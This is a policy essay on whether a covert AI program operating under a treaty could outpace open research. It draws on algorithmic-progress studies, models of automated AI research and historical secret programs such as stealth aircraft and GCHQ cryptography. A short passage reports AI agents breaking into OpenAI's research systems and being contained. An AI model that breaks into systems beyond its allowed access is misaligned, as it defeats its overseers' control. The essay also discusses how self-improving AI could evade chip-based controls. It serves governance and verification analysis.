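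Barnett's figures probably understate how much computing a program would use. They leave out most failed experiments, which papers seldom report. They also mostly leave out later work to check an idea on larger models, which often takes more computing than the original research. The catalogue omits unpublished work at closed companies and the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. On the other hand, most of these researchers had plenty of chips, and a team that was short of them would be more careful. If the research took ten times as much computing as Barnett estimates, a program with thousands of chips could still do it, but a team with sixteen might not be able to.

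### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Some improvements save far more computing than others, but Barnett's count treats them all as equal. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that better methods had cut the computing needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without particular innovations and measured how much computing each one saved. Most saved less than half the computing, and all the innovations they tested together made a small model only 7.9 times as efficient.

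Most of the missing progress seems to come from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. One was the move to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The other was a correction, published in 2022, to the rule developers used to divide computing between a larger model and more training text. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to a run of about 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, and estimate that the transformer gave a 352-fold gain and the corrected rule a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes make up 88% of the progress the researchers could account for.

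A secret team with a few chips could have discovered the transformer. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, but it was already large in the original experiments. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) calculate from the 2017 paper that the transformer matched its best rivals with a twentieth to a fiftieth of the computing.

The same team would probably have missed the new rule for dividing computing power. The old rule was wrong partly because it was based on models that were too small. The two rules give similar results at those sizes, and the difference appears only in larger runs, so a team confined to small experiments would have had little reason to doubt the old rule.

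People who train large models describe the same problem. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to a post in Epoch AI's newsletter. Scher cites a similar account from Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer of Google.

Small tests can also make a valuable idea look unimportant. Multi-query attention, a method that saves memory, attracted little interest in 2019 because researchers mainly tried it on small models that had memory to spare. It became important once models grew. Other published ideas may have failed a small test and still be valuable, and a program with a large hidden cluster could search the literature for them and retest them. This would count as the program's own research, although all the ideas would come from published work.

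Researchers disagree about how much scale matters. Josephson, who worked on the study with Sanderson, estimates in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that perhaps 99% of past gains depended on large amounts of computing. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that developers can often extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though the largest runs have become rarer. Josephson replies that the "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, which is enough to show which ideas will scale.

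If Josephson is right about that, a covert program with 10,000 chips is well placed because it could run many such experiments at once, but a team that stays within the legal limit of 16 chips is not.

The experimental evidence for scale-dependence is also thin. The largest experiments by Gundlach and colleagues used about 10^18 FLOP, so their estimate for 2023 extrapolates about ten-thousandfold. Sanderson and colleagues used models with at most 165 million parameters. Neither group ran experiments on training data, which may matter more than algorithms or scale. An Epoch AI newsletter post, which does not necessarily reflect the organisation's views, suggests that better data accounts for most of the recent gains in efficiency. It notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. A secret program could hardly place orders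 of that size with the usual suppliers, so it would have to make its own data or generate it with a downloaded model.

### Finding people, and keeping them quiet

Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI development. The low end includes only technical staff at the leading companies. Because few people have the skills to advance the frontier, inspectors and intelligence agencies would have a fairly short list to watch. If a program hired 200 people from a list of 10,000, one in fifty would disappear from public view.

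Scher suggests several ways to make hiring riskier for a secret program. Governments could pay whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, giving informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and paying out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to a whistleblower's family, or run sting operations that recruit for fake covert projects, so that anyone who received a real offer would have to wonder whether it was a sting. These measures would work less well against a great power, which could quietly reassign staff from its own companies and keep their families in the country.

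A research ban would also leave a secret program with less open research to borrow. Scher informally guesses that criminalizing frontier research would cut the effort going into it to 1–10% of its former level. Scher calls this figure speculative, and it depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the ban.

The earlier illustration of a private lead shows how much this could matter. Suppose a secret program does a fiftieth as much research as the open field did before the ban, and the field rediscovers 5% of the program's private findings each month. If the field's progress and rate of rediscovery both fall in proportion to its effort, the results over two years are as follows, with all progress measured in months at the field's pre-ban pace.

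| Open research effort | Open progress | Program's lead over the open field | Program's total progress | Share from its own research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 24 months | 0.3 months | 24.3 months | 1% |
| 10% of former level | 2.4 months | 0.45 months | 2.9 months | 16% |
| 1% of former level | 0.24 months | 0.5 months | 0.7 months | 67% |

The ban barely changes the program's lead, but it cuts the program's total progress by about 90% or more. A small secret program makes most of its progress because other people publish. If they stop, it has to rely on its own staff, as the parity argument says, and 24 months of hiding buys it less than three months of progress. (The program could still use everything published before the ban, including ideas that nobody had tested at scale.)

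### What secrecy costs the research

Secrecy makes the remaining researchers less productive. Scher notes that people do better research when they record their ideas and experiments, but that inspectors with a search warrant could find these records. A program that keeps poor records to avoid this risk may repeat its own failed experiments. If it divides its staff into cells that don't know about each other's work, two cells may spend months on the same failed approach.

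A secret program also has fewer people to catch its mistakes. Researchers at OpenAI published the faulty rule for dividing computing power between model size and training data in 2020, and a team at DeepMind corrected it two years later. A secret program can read corrections to published work, but outsiders won't correct findings it keeps private.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some figures on how tighter security affects AI research. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had broken into its research systems. It shut down the service that its training ran on and brought it back with many more restrictions. The computing used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rearranged their work. In August OpenAI moved its most capable models, the Astra class, into more secure research environments, and within a week the number of chips working on them fell by another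 59%. Researchers' switch to other models made up for about 85% of that drop.

These figures are an imperfect guide to how much secrecy hinders research. They measure how chips were allocated, and the effect on discoveries may have been larger or smaller. OpenAI was trying to contain its models, whereas a covert program would be hiding from inspectors, and part of the fall in July came from a deliberate two-week pause. Still, the figures suggest that new restrictions disrupt work for a few weeks before researchers find other things to do. A covert program has a harder task because it can't move its work somewhere less restricted.

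### Could a downloaded model do the research?

AI models could remove much of this difficulty. A program can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow, without human researchers noticeably disappearing from conferences. Scher points out that models doing research would be considerably harder to detect than human researchers, especially if the models were small enough to run on consumer hardware.

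AI systems might also improve themselves. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that can do all AI research without human help. It finds better algorithms, which make it more capable or let more copies run on the same chips, and it then finds the next ones sooner. But discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones.

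A single number, r, describes which effect wins. It is the number of times that software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Call the efficiency S and the accumulated research R, so that S = R^r in suitable units. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, the pace of research is proportional to S. It follows that

growth rate of S = r × S^(1 − 1/r)

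If r is greater than 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. If r is less than 1, growth slows down. The table shows the effect for a program whose first doubling takes six months.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Time for a 16-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 7.5 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 2 years |
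| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.3 months | 4.8 months | 4.2 months | 20 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months | 15 months |

Eth and Davidson's best guess from past progress is that r is between about 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 if the number of chips stays fixed, because past researchers had more chips every year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites a later analysis with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. So r could easily be above or below 1.

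Eth and Davidson assume a fixed number of chips for simplicity, but the assumption fits a covert program fairly well, since such a program could add few chips once an agreement was in force. If r were well above 1, the program could keep accelerating anyway, and an agreement that controlled only chips would not stop it.

### Do chips limit the loop?

Sceptics doubt that more AI researchers would help much without more chips to run experiments on. They are right if research labour and computing are complements, because the extra researchers would mostly wait for experiments to finish. If the two are substitutes, a program can make up for a lack of chips with more or cleverer researchers.

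Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to determine whether labour can substitute for computing in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimate that the two are substitutes in their simpler model, but complements in a version that accounts for the growing size of the best models, and so of the relevant experiments. Because the same data support both answers, they can't establish which is right.

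Eth and Davidson describe several ways around a shortage of chips. AI researchers could remove bugs before an experiment starts, watch it continuously, and stop it as soon as the result is clear. They could run small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. They could also work on prompting, fine-tuning and the software around a model, which don't need large runs. More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments.

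Training a new model also takes months, which would slow the loop even if ideas came instantly. Eth and Davidson answer that a program could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for improving the model.

The Epoch AI post is more skeptical. If much of the past gain came from running a few scale-dependent methods in ever larger runs, then estimates of r count progress from more chips as progress from research. Eth and Davidson had raised a related worry, that researchers used to find easy improvements each time a new scale became possible. A covert program with 10,000 chips would have few of these left to find, because it would work at a scale that leading companies passed years ago, where thousands of people have already looked.

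The same author doubts that progress would become explosive, but personally estimates about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in one year. The author also accepts that AI systems might get around the bottleneck by making better training data.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the inputs that could run short: human labour for the tasks AI can't do, data, and computing for experiments, training and running the AI researchers. A covert program would be short of most of these, but running the AI researchers may limit it least. OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in August 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At that rate, AI use by a thousand researchers would cost about $220 million a year, less than the price of 10,000 H100s. Experiments and training would probably limit the program more.

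### What the leading companies report

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. At the time, its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a human. OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

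However, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed a human to step in at least once. Planning what to research made up a tiny share of the agents' output. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI had also acquired many more chips since 2025, so it is hard to know how much of the increase came from the agents. OpenAI names computing as another limit on progress, which may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

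Similarly, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own software. The essay compares this with a human career, in which junior staff carry out tasks that others have specified, more experienced staff design their own approach to a goal, and the most senior staff decide which problems are worth working on. Current AI still cannot design its own successor.

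Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, though AI was automating some parts of it. About seven weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

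These two statements conflict less than they seem to. The News International describes self-improvement as AI systems helping scientists design, train, debug and improve the next models, and that help can be a major factor while humans stay in charge. Google also released newer models between the two statements. Still, I would not read the later statement as a retraction of the October report, because the report was a formal safety assessment, while an interview lets a chief executive present the company in a good light.

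Senior people at several of these companies expect more. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces a statement signed by chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, among others. It says the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", and it adds that the resulting speed-up is hard to predict. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* similarly concludes that productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

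For a covert program, AI that helps researchers may be nearly as useful as AI that replaces them. Agents already do much of the coding, debugging and monitoring that used to take a large staff. In these reports, they are weakest at choosing what to work on, which takes a few people with good judgement. A program that once needed several hundred specialists might manage with a few dozen and many agents, and would be much easier to hide.

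### When could open models do this work?

All of these reports describe closed models. A covert program could rent one, but it would have to send its secret research to the company that runs the model. To keep its work private it needs an open-weight model, and less is known about how well those do research. The nearest evidence is the American government's private coding test, on which the open model GLM-5.2 scored little more than half as high as the closed GPT-5.5. The test involves rewriting programs, which is only one part of AI research, but one that agents are supposed to be good at.

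If open models trail closed ones by eight to ten months on private tests, an open model should match OpenAI's research intern roughly between May and July 2027. If OpenAI meets its target of March 2028 for an automated researcher, an open equivalent should follow around the end of that year. Both dates could slip because OpenAI's researchers may use models that outsiders have never tested, or because open developers might lose access to the closed models they learn from. An agreement that stopped AI development before then could prevent such a model from being released.

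Until it exists, the parity argument mostly holds. A secret program can afford the experiments, but few people can choose them well and interpret the results. With only a small team of such people, it would stay close to whatever the open field had published. The main exception is a great power that could move whole research groups into secret work.

Once anyone can download a model that does AI research well, a secret program could start level with the open frontier and move past it. A research ban would hold back everyone who obeyed it, while the program's AI models carried on doing research at full speed, so the program could do more research than the whole open field. Its progress would depend mainly on how many chips it had hidden and how much good research a given number of chips can produce. The agreement's timing would also matter a great deal, because inspectors can look for hidden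 chips after a treaty takes effect, but they can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

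## Have secret programs built on open work gone beyond it before?

Some secret programs have taken published science well beyond what its authors had achieved, while others fell behind even though they could read or steal almost anything they wanted. None closely matches a covert AI program, since few broke a treaty and none could download a rival's finished product. But they give some idea of what a program needs besides access to other people's work.

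### Stealth aircraft

In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a theory of how radio waves scatter from objects with sharp edges. The usual method, physical optics, was inaccurate near edges because it left out the extra currents that a radar beam creates there. Ufimtsev's theory accounted for them, as IEEE's *Physical theory of diffraction* explains. The US Air Force then translated the work into English.

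Denys Overholser, a Lockheed engineer, came across the translation in the 1970s. *History of Stealth Aircraft* (Greenspun, 2016) reproduces the account of Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secretive design shop, the Skunk Works. In it, Overholser tells Rich that the paper gave them a way to calculate the radar echo from a wing's surface and from its edge, and to add the two together.

Lockheed still had to turn this into an aeroplane. Its engineers used a computer program called Echo 1 to predict how a shape would show up on radar. According to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, Echo 1 could calculate in only two dimensions, so the designers used flat panels instead of smooth curves. Lockheed and Northrop tested rival models on a radar range, and Lockheed won a contract to build two flying demonstrators.

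The Americans had also done a good deal of groundwork. Bahret (1993) traces the Air Force's own research on radar echoes back to the early 1950s, and CSET's *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* traces work on radar-absorbing materials back to the Second World War. A document in the CIA's archive puts later American spending on stealth at nearly $1 billion in fiscal 1982 alone.

Lockheed presented its F-117A to the Air Force that year, according to Library Journal's *Stealth*. No other country fielded a stealth combat aircraft of its own design until China's J-20 entered service in 2017, about 35 years later. Secrecy explains only part of that lead, because the Pentagon revealed the F-117A in 1988 and its rivals still needed almost three decades to field an equivalent.

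Lockheed got ahead through its own work, as step 5 of the parity argument requires. But it is hard to argue that open research helped it least, because Lockheed used Ufimtsev's theory directly in the design that put it ahead. Soviet engineers had the same theory years earlier, in their own language, and could have asked its author for help, but they had less reason to use it. CSET recounts that Soviet-made air defences had destroyed many American-made aircraft in Vietnam and in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, so the United States badly needed a way past radar.

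### Secret cryptography

Unlike stealth, which needed factories and test ranges, cryptography needs very little equipment, and a handful of people working in secret have been years ahead of everyone else.

In the 1960s James Ellis worked for CESG, the part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ that protected official communications. The armed forces had trouble distributing the secret keys they needed to read each other's messages, and everyone assumed secure communication was impossible without them. Ellis recounts in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he changed his mind after reading a wartime report from Bell Telephone. The report described a scheme in which the person receiving a phone call adds noise to the line, which drowns out the speaker for any eavesdropper, and then subtracts the noise. The receiver needs no key from the speaker because the receiver takes part in the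 encryption.

Ellis proved in 1970 that written messages could work in a similar way. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and sends out the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the two primes, and nobody knows a quick way to recover them from a large enough product. Malcolm Williamson soon found other methods, including one that lets two people agree on a secret key over an open line. Academics later discovered all of this independently and called it public-key cryptography.

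IBM had a longer lead in a different part of the subject. Its researchers designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. DES mixes a message with a secret key over sixteen rounds, so an attacker who tries to follow one message through it soon gets lost. *Differential cryptanalysis* follows the difference between two messages instead. If the cipher combines message pieces a and b with the same piece of key k, using the operation XOR (written ⊕), then

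(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key cancels out when the attacker compares two messages encrypted with it, so the attacker can look for differences that tend to pass through the rounds in predictable ways. With enough pairs of messages, the attacker can use those patterns to work out the key.

Coppersmith (1994) disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that IBM's team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and designed DES to resist it. The team kept the technique secret after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, because it would work against many other ciphers. Academics published it around 1990.

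The complete DES cipher was public for over a decade before outsiders understood the main reason for its design, although they worked out several of the design rules by studying it. People who download an open-weight model are in much the same position.

| Discovery | Known in secret | Published openly | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography is possible | January 1970 | 1976 | About 6 years |
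| A practical method using two primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | Nearly 3½ years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | August 1976 or earlier | November 1976 | At least 3 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | About 1990 | About 16 years |

How much these programs owed to open work is debatable. Cocks used the published mathematics of prime numbers, but the Bell report that set Ellis thinking was not ordinary open literature. According to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, the US government had classified the idea. The British discovery is therefore evidence that a small secret team can beat the open field, but weaker evidence that published research helped it do so.

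GCHQ also got little from its lead compared with what the open field achieved after catching up. The agency disclosed its work only in 1997, when public-key cryptography was already spreading across the internet. Most internet security protocols now rely on it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* also credits the academics Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman with introducing digital signatures. Ellis acknowledges that GCHQ did not anticipate one family of public-key methods, whose security turned out to be weak.

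### Flame

Flame, spy software that researchers found on computers in the Middle East in 2012, looked at first like another case of secret work being ahead of open research. It spread by posing as a Windows update, which required a forged Microsoft signature. Its makers got one by exploiting a weakness in MD5, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint. They built two certificates with the same fingerprint, so Microsoft's signature on the harmless one was also valid for the other.

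Published research had shown how to do this. A Chinese team produced the first practical MD5 collisions in 2004, and Marc Stevens and colleagues published a much more flexible attack in 2007 and released the code in June 2009. But when Stevens examined Flame at CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science, he found that it used a previously unknown variant of the attack, which he judged had taken "world-class cryptanalysis" to design. Flame's makers probably carried out their attack in February 2010 and may well have been developing it before the public code came out.

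Flame's attack looked less impressive after Fillinger and Stevens reconstructed most of its method in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*. They estimated that it took the equivalent of 2^49.3 basic MD5 operations, around 27 times as many as the published attack, which took about 2^44.55 for the same kind of result. Even with the best possible settings, Flame's method would have taken about four times as much computing as the published attack. Fillinger and Stevens saw real expertise but no sign of superior techniques.

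Flame's makers may have had a better technique and held it back. The cryptographer Matt Blaze, quoted in Network Computing, expected intelligence agencies to be very reluctant to put a new technique into software that an enemy might capture. Fillinger and Stevens doubt this explanation, because outsiders then had no known way to reconstruct such an attack, and a cautious agency could have used the public code. Flame therefore seems to have matched open research rather than gone beyond it. Its success owed a lot to an oversight at Microsoft, which had left one licensing service using MD5 after banning it elsewhere.

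Secret cryptographers were sixteen years ahead of open research on a technique discovered in 1974, but their lead had disappeared in the case of an attack carried out in 2010. Academic cryptography had grown from almost nothing into a large field in between. Three or four cases that happened to come to light are too few to establish a trend, but a secret team would plausibly find a small open field easier to beat. Open AI research is enormous today, and a ban could shrink it to something closer to the small field of academic cryptography in the 1970s.

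### Copying IBM

The Soviet Union had capable computer designers. Its BESM-6, which went into production in 1968, could do about a million operations a second. But in the late 1960s the government chose to make its next family of computers, the Unified System, compatible with IBM's System/360. IBM had announced the System/360 in 1964 and published manuals describing how programs should run on it. A compatible machine could run a huge stock of existing software.

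The first Unified System machines appeared in 1972, two years after IBM announced the successor to the System/360. Even the fastest of the early models was slower than the BESM-6. Soviet engineers could now use American software, but each time IBM changed its designs, they had to study the new machine before they could start work on their own version.

Some Soviet designers opposed the decision at the time, and people still argue about whether it ruined a promising domestic industry. It may have mattered less than its critics think, because Soviet factories struggled to make reliable chips and disk drives in quantity, which would have held back an original design too. The copying was hardly a secret, so this case is better evidence about imitation than about secrecy.

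### What East Germany's spies were worth

East Germany also copied the System/360, but relied heavily on theft. Its secret police, the Stasi, kept a database of the information that informants in the West sent back, which survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used these records to estimate how much the stolen information was worth. The parity argument doesn't cover theft, but their study is unusually good evidence of what a follower can do with other people's knowledge.

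The database recorded 189,725 pieces of information that arrived between 1970 and 1989. In their 2017 working paper, Glitz and Meyersson used keywords to match these to 16 sectors of the economy. For each sector in East and West Germany, they calculated *total factor productivity*, which is output relative to the labour and capital used. They then tested whether sectors that had received more stolen information over the previous three years narrowed the productivity gap with the West more over the next three, allowing for the initial gap and each country's patenting.

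An increase of one standard deviation in the flow of information was associated with a narrowing of the gap by 6.9 percentage points on the study's logarithmic scale. The Stasi may have spied hardest where East German industry was about to catch up anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson looked separately at information from informants who were already in place in 1970, and at what happened when productive informants stopped reporting, for instance because they retired. The estimated benefit was larger in both cases. They also found no similar effect when they compared West Germany with 18 other developed countries, which had not received the information.

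The published paper estimates that, without espionage, East German productivity as a fraction of West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower in 1989. The working paper puts West Germany at 2.9 times as productive as East Germany that year. Together, these figures imply that West Germany would have been about 3.3 times as productive without the spying. Espionage gave the East a worthwhile gain, but the West stayed far ahead.

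East Germany's electronics sector fell further behind West Germany's even though it was the Stasi's main target. West German productivity in the sector was 4.8 times the East's in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the 1989 figure would have been 6.6 without espionage. Espionage therefore slowed the sector's relative decline but didn't reverse it, as the earlier equation for diffusion predicts for a follower whose own research is slower than the leader's.

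The data also fit poorly with that equation's implication that a follower borrows most when it is furthest behind. A given amount of stolen information helped about twelve times as much where East German industry was closest to West German as where it was furthest behind, and where it was furthest behind the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Engineers who were nearly level could presumably use a stolen design, while those far behind could not understand it or lacked the equipment. This is bad news for inspectors facing a capable covert program, since borrowing might remain valuable right up to the frontier. "Closest" is relative, though, and most of these industries were still a long way behind.

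The Stasi gave its top mark for value to only 2.8% of the intelligence items it graded, and much of the measured benefit seems to have come from such items.

Espionage also displaced East Germany's own research. Sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, while patenting in West Germany did not change. In the working paper's simulation, the lost research cancelled roughly a quarter of the gains from spying. Some of the fall in patents may reflect research that continued without being patented, since an engineer who improved a stolen design could hardly patent the result. Meyersson, quoted by OODA Loop, said of espionage that "It's not a strategy to become a world leader."

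Historians tend to judge the spying more harshly than the economists do. According to Georgia Tech, Kristie Macrakis has argued that it ultimately failed, and that the secrecy it required clashed with the openness science needs. In her account, copying worked for early targets such as the IBM mainframe but stalled when East Germany tried to make an advanced memory chip. In *Out of Sight*, Zatlin questions whether the Stasi was even good at spying, because its officers understood much less than they collected. These judgements are compatible with the economists' estimate, since a program can raise productivity a little and still fail to match Western electronics, which was the government's goal.

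### The Soviet biological weapons program

The closest parallel to a covert AI program is the Soviet biological weapons program after 1972, because it secretly broke a treaty while drawing on open foreign science. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature that year, forbids its parties to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its program, much of it under Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise.

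Western molecular biology was advancing quickly at the time, and nearly all of it appeared in journals anyone could read. Soviet biology was weaker because the state had suppressed genetics for decades under the influence of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected it. Senior Soviet scientists, including Yuri Ovchinnikov of the Academy of Sciences, persuaded the leadership that the new methods had military uses. They also saw military money as a way to rebuild their field.

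The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people in laboratories and production plants across the country. It stayed largely hidden for about seventeen years. An accidental release of anthrax at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed more than sixty people and made Western governments suspicious, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders learned the program's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

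The Soviet Union got ahead of its rivals in biological weapons because the United States had given up its offensive program in 1969 and other parties to the convention had promised not to have one. In biology itself, it never caught up with the West and continued to rely on Western published research. Under an agreement, a covert AI program could similarly have the world's most dangerous systems without having the best science.

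Historians generally consider the Soviet bioweapons program's results poor for the effort involved. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas documented the program at length in their 2012 history. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied why bioweapons programs fail, puts much of the blame on how it was organised. Secrecy kept its teams apart, so they could not easily share practical know-how or learn from each other's failures. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, gave a more alarming account of its achievements. Outsiders cannot fully settle the question because Russia has never opened the military laboratories involved.

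The convention also left civilian biology unrestricted, so the Soviet program could draw on a growing open literature for as long as it ran. A covert AI program would lose that advantage if an agreement included an effective ban on research.

### AI companies that read more than they publish

The leading AI companies already combine open research with private work. OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. By 2023, OpenAI was withholding GPT-4's size, design and training data. Epoch AI notes that the big labs still follow the academic literature.

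*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), measures how much AI companies disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data and computing were among the topics companies disclosed least about. The index changed many of its criteria and added new companies between those years, so some of the fall may not reflect a real drop in disclosure. It also covers disclosure in general, which is different from publishing research. But several companies stopped revealing things they had revealed before, and OpenAI's score fell by 14 points.

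These companies have nevertheless stayed about eight to ten months ahead of open models on private tests. This is direct evidence that a developer can draw freely on open research, withhold its own findings and keep a lead for years.

It is much weaker evidence that the withheld research is what keeps them ahead, because these companies also have far more computing power. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. A rough calculation suggests how much that could explain. At the threefold yearly gain from better methods assumed earlier, a tenfold advantage in computing is worth

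ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

of progress in methods. Even if distillation wins the follower back a year of that, the leader should still be about thirteen months ahead when both sides know exactly the same things. The measured lead is shorter than that, so chips alone could account for all of it. (The tenfold figure covers everything the companies spent on computing, though, and the gap between individual training runs may be smaller.)

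Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. The leading companies also have more money for data and many more customers to learn from.

A clean test would need two developers with the same chips and staff, only one of which published its work, and no such pair exists. The closest case is xAI, which had the largest known training run in mid-2026 and tied for the lowest score on the transparency index, at 14. Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 models were probably inefficient for their size. Chips and secrecy together therefore do not guarantee a lead, but one company's record is weak evidence of how much either contributes.

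### What the successful programs had in common

| Program | Resources | Talent | Large facilities | Contact with outside researchers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth aircraft | Very large | Strong, with decades of groundwork | Essential | Read open work; rival firms competed | About 35 years ahead |
| British public-key cryptography | Tiny | A few gifted people | None | Read open mathematics | Up to 6 years ahead |
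| Differential cryptanalysis at IBM | Small | Strong | None | Advice from the NSA | About 16 years ahead |
| Flame | Probably state-backed | Strong | None | Probably read open papers | Roughly level |
| Soviet copies of IBM | Large | Good designers, weak industry | Essential | Limited | Years behind |
| East German espionage | Moderate | Too thin in electronics | Essential | Informants, under a trade embargo | Still far behind |
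| Soviet biological weapons | Very large | Uneven | Essential | Read open journals; teams kept apart | Ahead in weapons, behind in science |
| Closed AI companies | Very large | Among the best | Essential | Extensive; staff change employers | 8–10 months ahead |

Talent seems to matter in all of these cases, but money matters only in some. Three people at GCHQ beat academic researchers because the problem needed a good idea and hardly any equipment. Stealth needed both good ideas and a rich country's aircraft industry. East Germany could steal the ideas for a chip but had no comparable industry to use them in.

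AI research falls somewhere between cryptography and stealth. A small covert team might well find something the open field has missed, but turning it into a much stronger model would usually take a large cluster. Without one, the team could be years ahead in knowledge but, like GCHQ, get little practical use from it.

The effect of contact with outsiders is harder to judge, because every program that got ahead could read open work, but so could most of those that stayed behind. Whether staff could discuss and criticise each other's work may matter more. Lockheed had to beat Northrop in a contest on the radar range, while biologists in the Soviet program often did not know what other institutes were doing. A covert program under inspection would have strong reasons to organise itself as the Soviet program did.

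### The secrets still missing from the list

Counting these cases gives a misleading estimate of the success rate, because secrets that still give their owners an advantage are the least likely to become public. Ellis explains that cryptographers normally release their secrets only when there is clearly nothing more to gain from secrecy. GCHQ kept its discovery secret for 27 years, even though open researchers also had it for the last 20.

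There may be other discoveries of that kind. After IBM's early knowledge of differential cryptanalysis became public, the cryptographer Adi Shamir challenged Coppersmith to say that he had found no stronger attack on DES since. Coppersmith chose not to answer, according to *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, so we can't tell whether he had found one. Sweetman writes that even the history of stealth, one of the most famous secret programs, is "still not complete", because many separate groups worked on it and rarely spoke to each other.

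Failures are also missing from the record. An agency that spends years rediscovering published results has no reason to announce it, and declassified successes make better stories. Nobody knows whether the record omits more failures or more successes.

A defector exposed the Soviet biologists, infected computers led researchers to Flame, and GCHQ disclosed its own secret. A covert AI program that kept its models inside its own buildings would leave no infected computers to examine, and its government could hardly admit to breaking an agreement. If inspectors missed the program's chips, it would probably stay secret until someone defected.

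## Is parity with open models enough for serious cyberattacks?

A covert program that never gets past the open frontier could still do some kinds of serious harm with the models it has downloaded. Breaking into a hospital computer that nobody has updated for ten years only takes a model that can exploit ten-year-old flaws, however good the best models have become since. This is a *fixed-level harm*, and parity is enough for it once open models reach the necessary level. An attacker who wants to stay inside a defence ministry's network has to evade staff who are hunting for intruders with the best models they can get. This is a *relative harm*, because the attacker needs an advantage over the defender, and a program that is only level with the open frontier may never have one.

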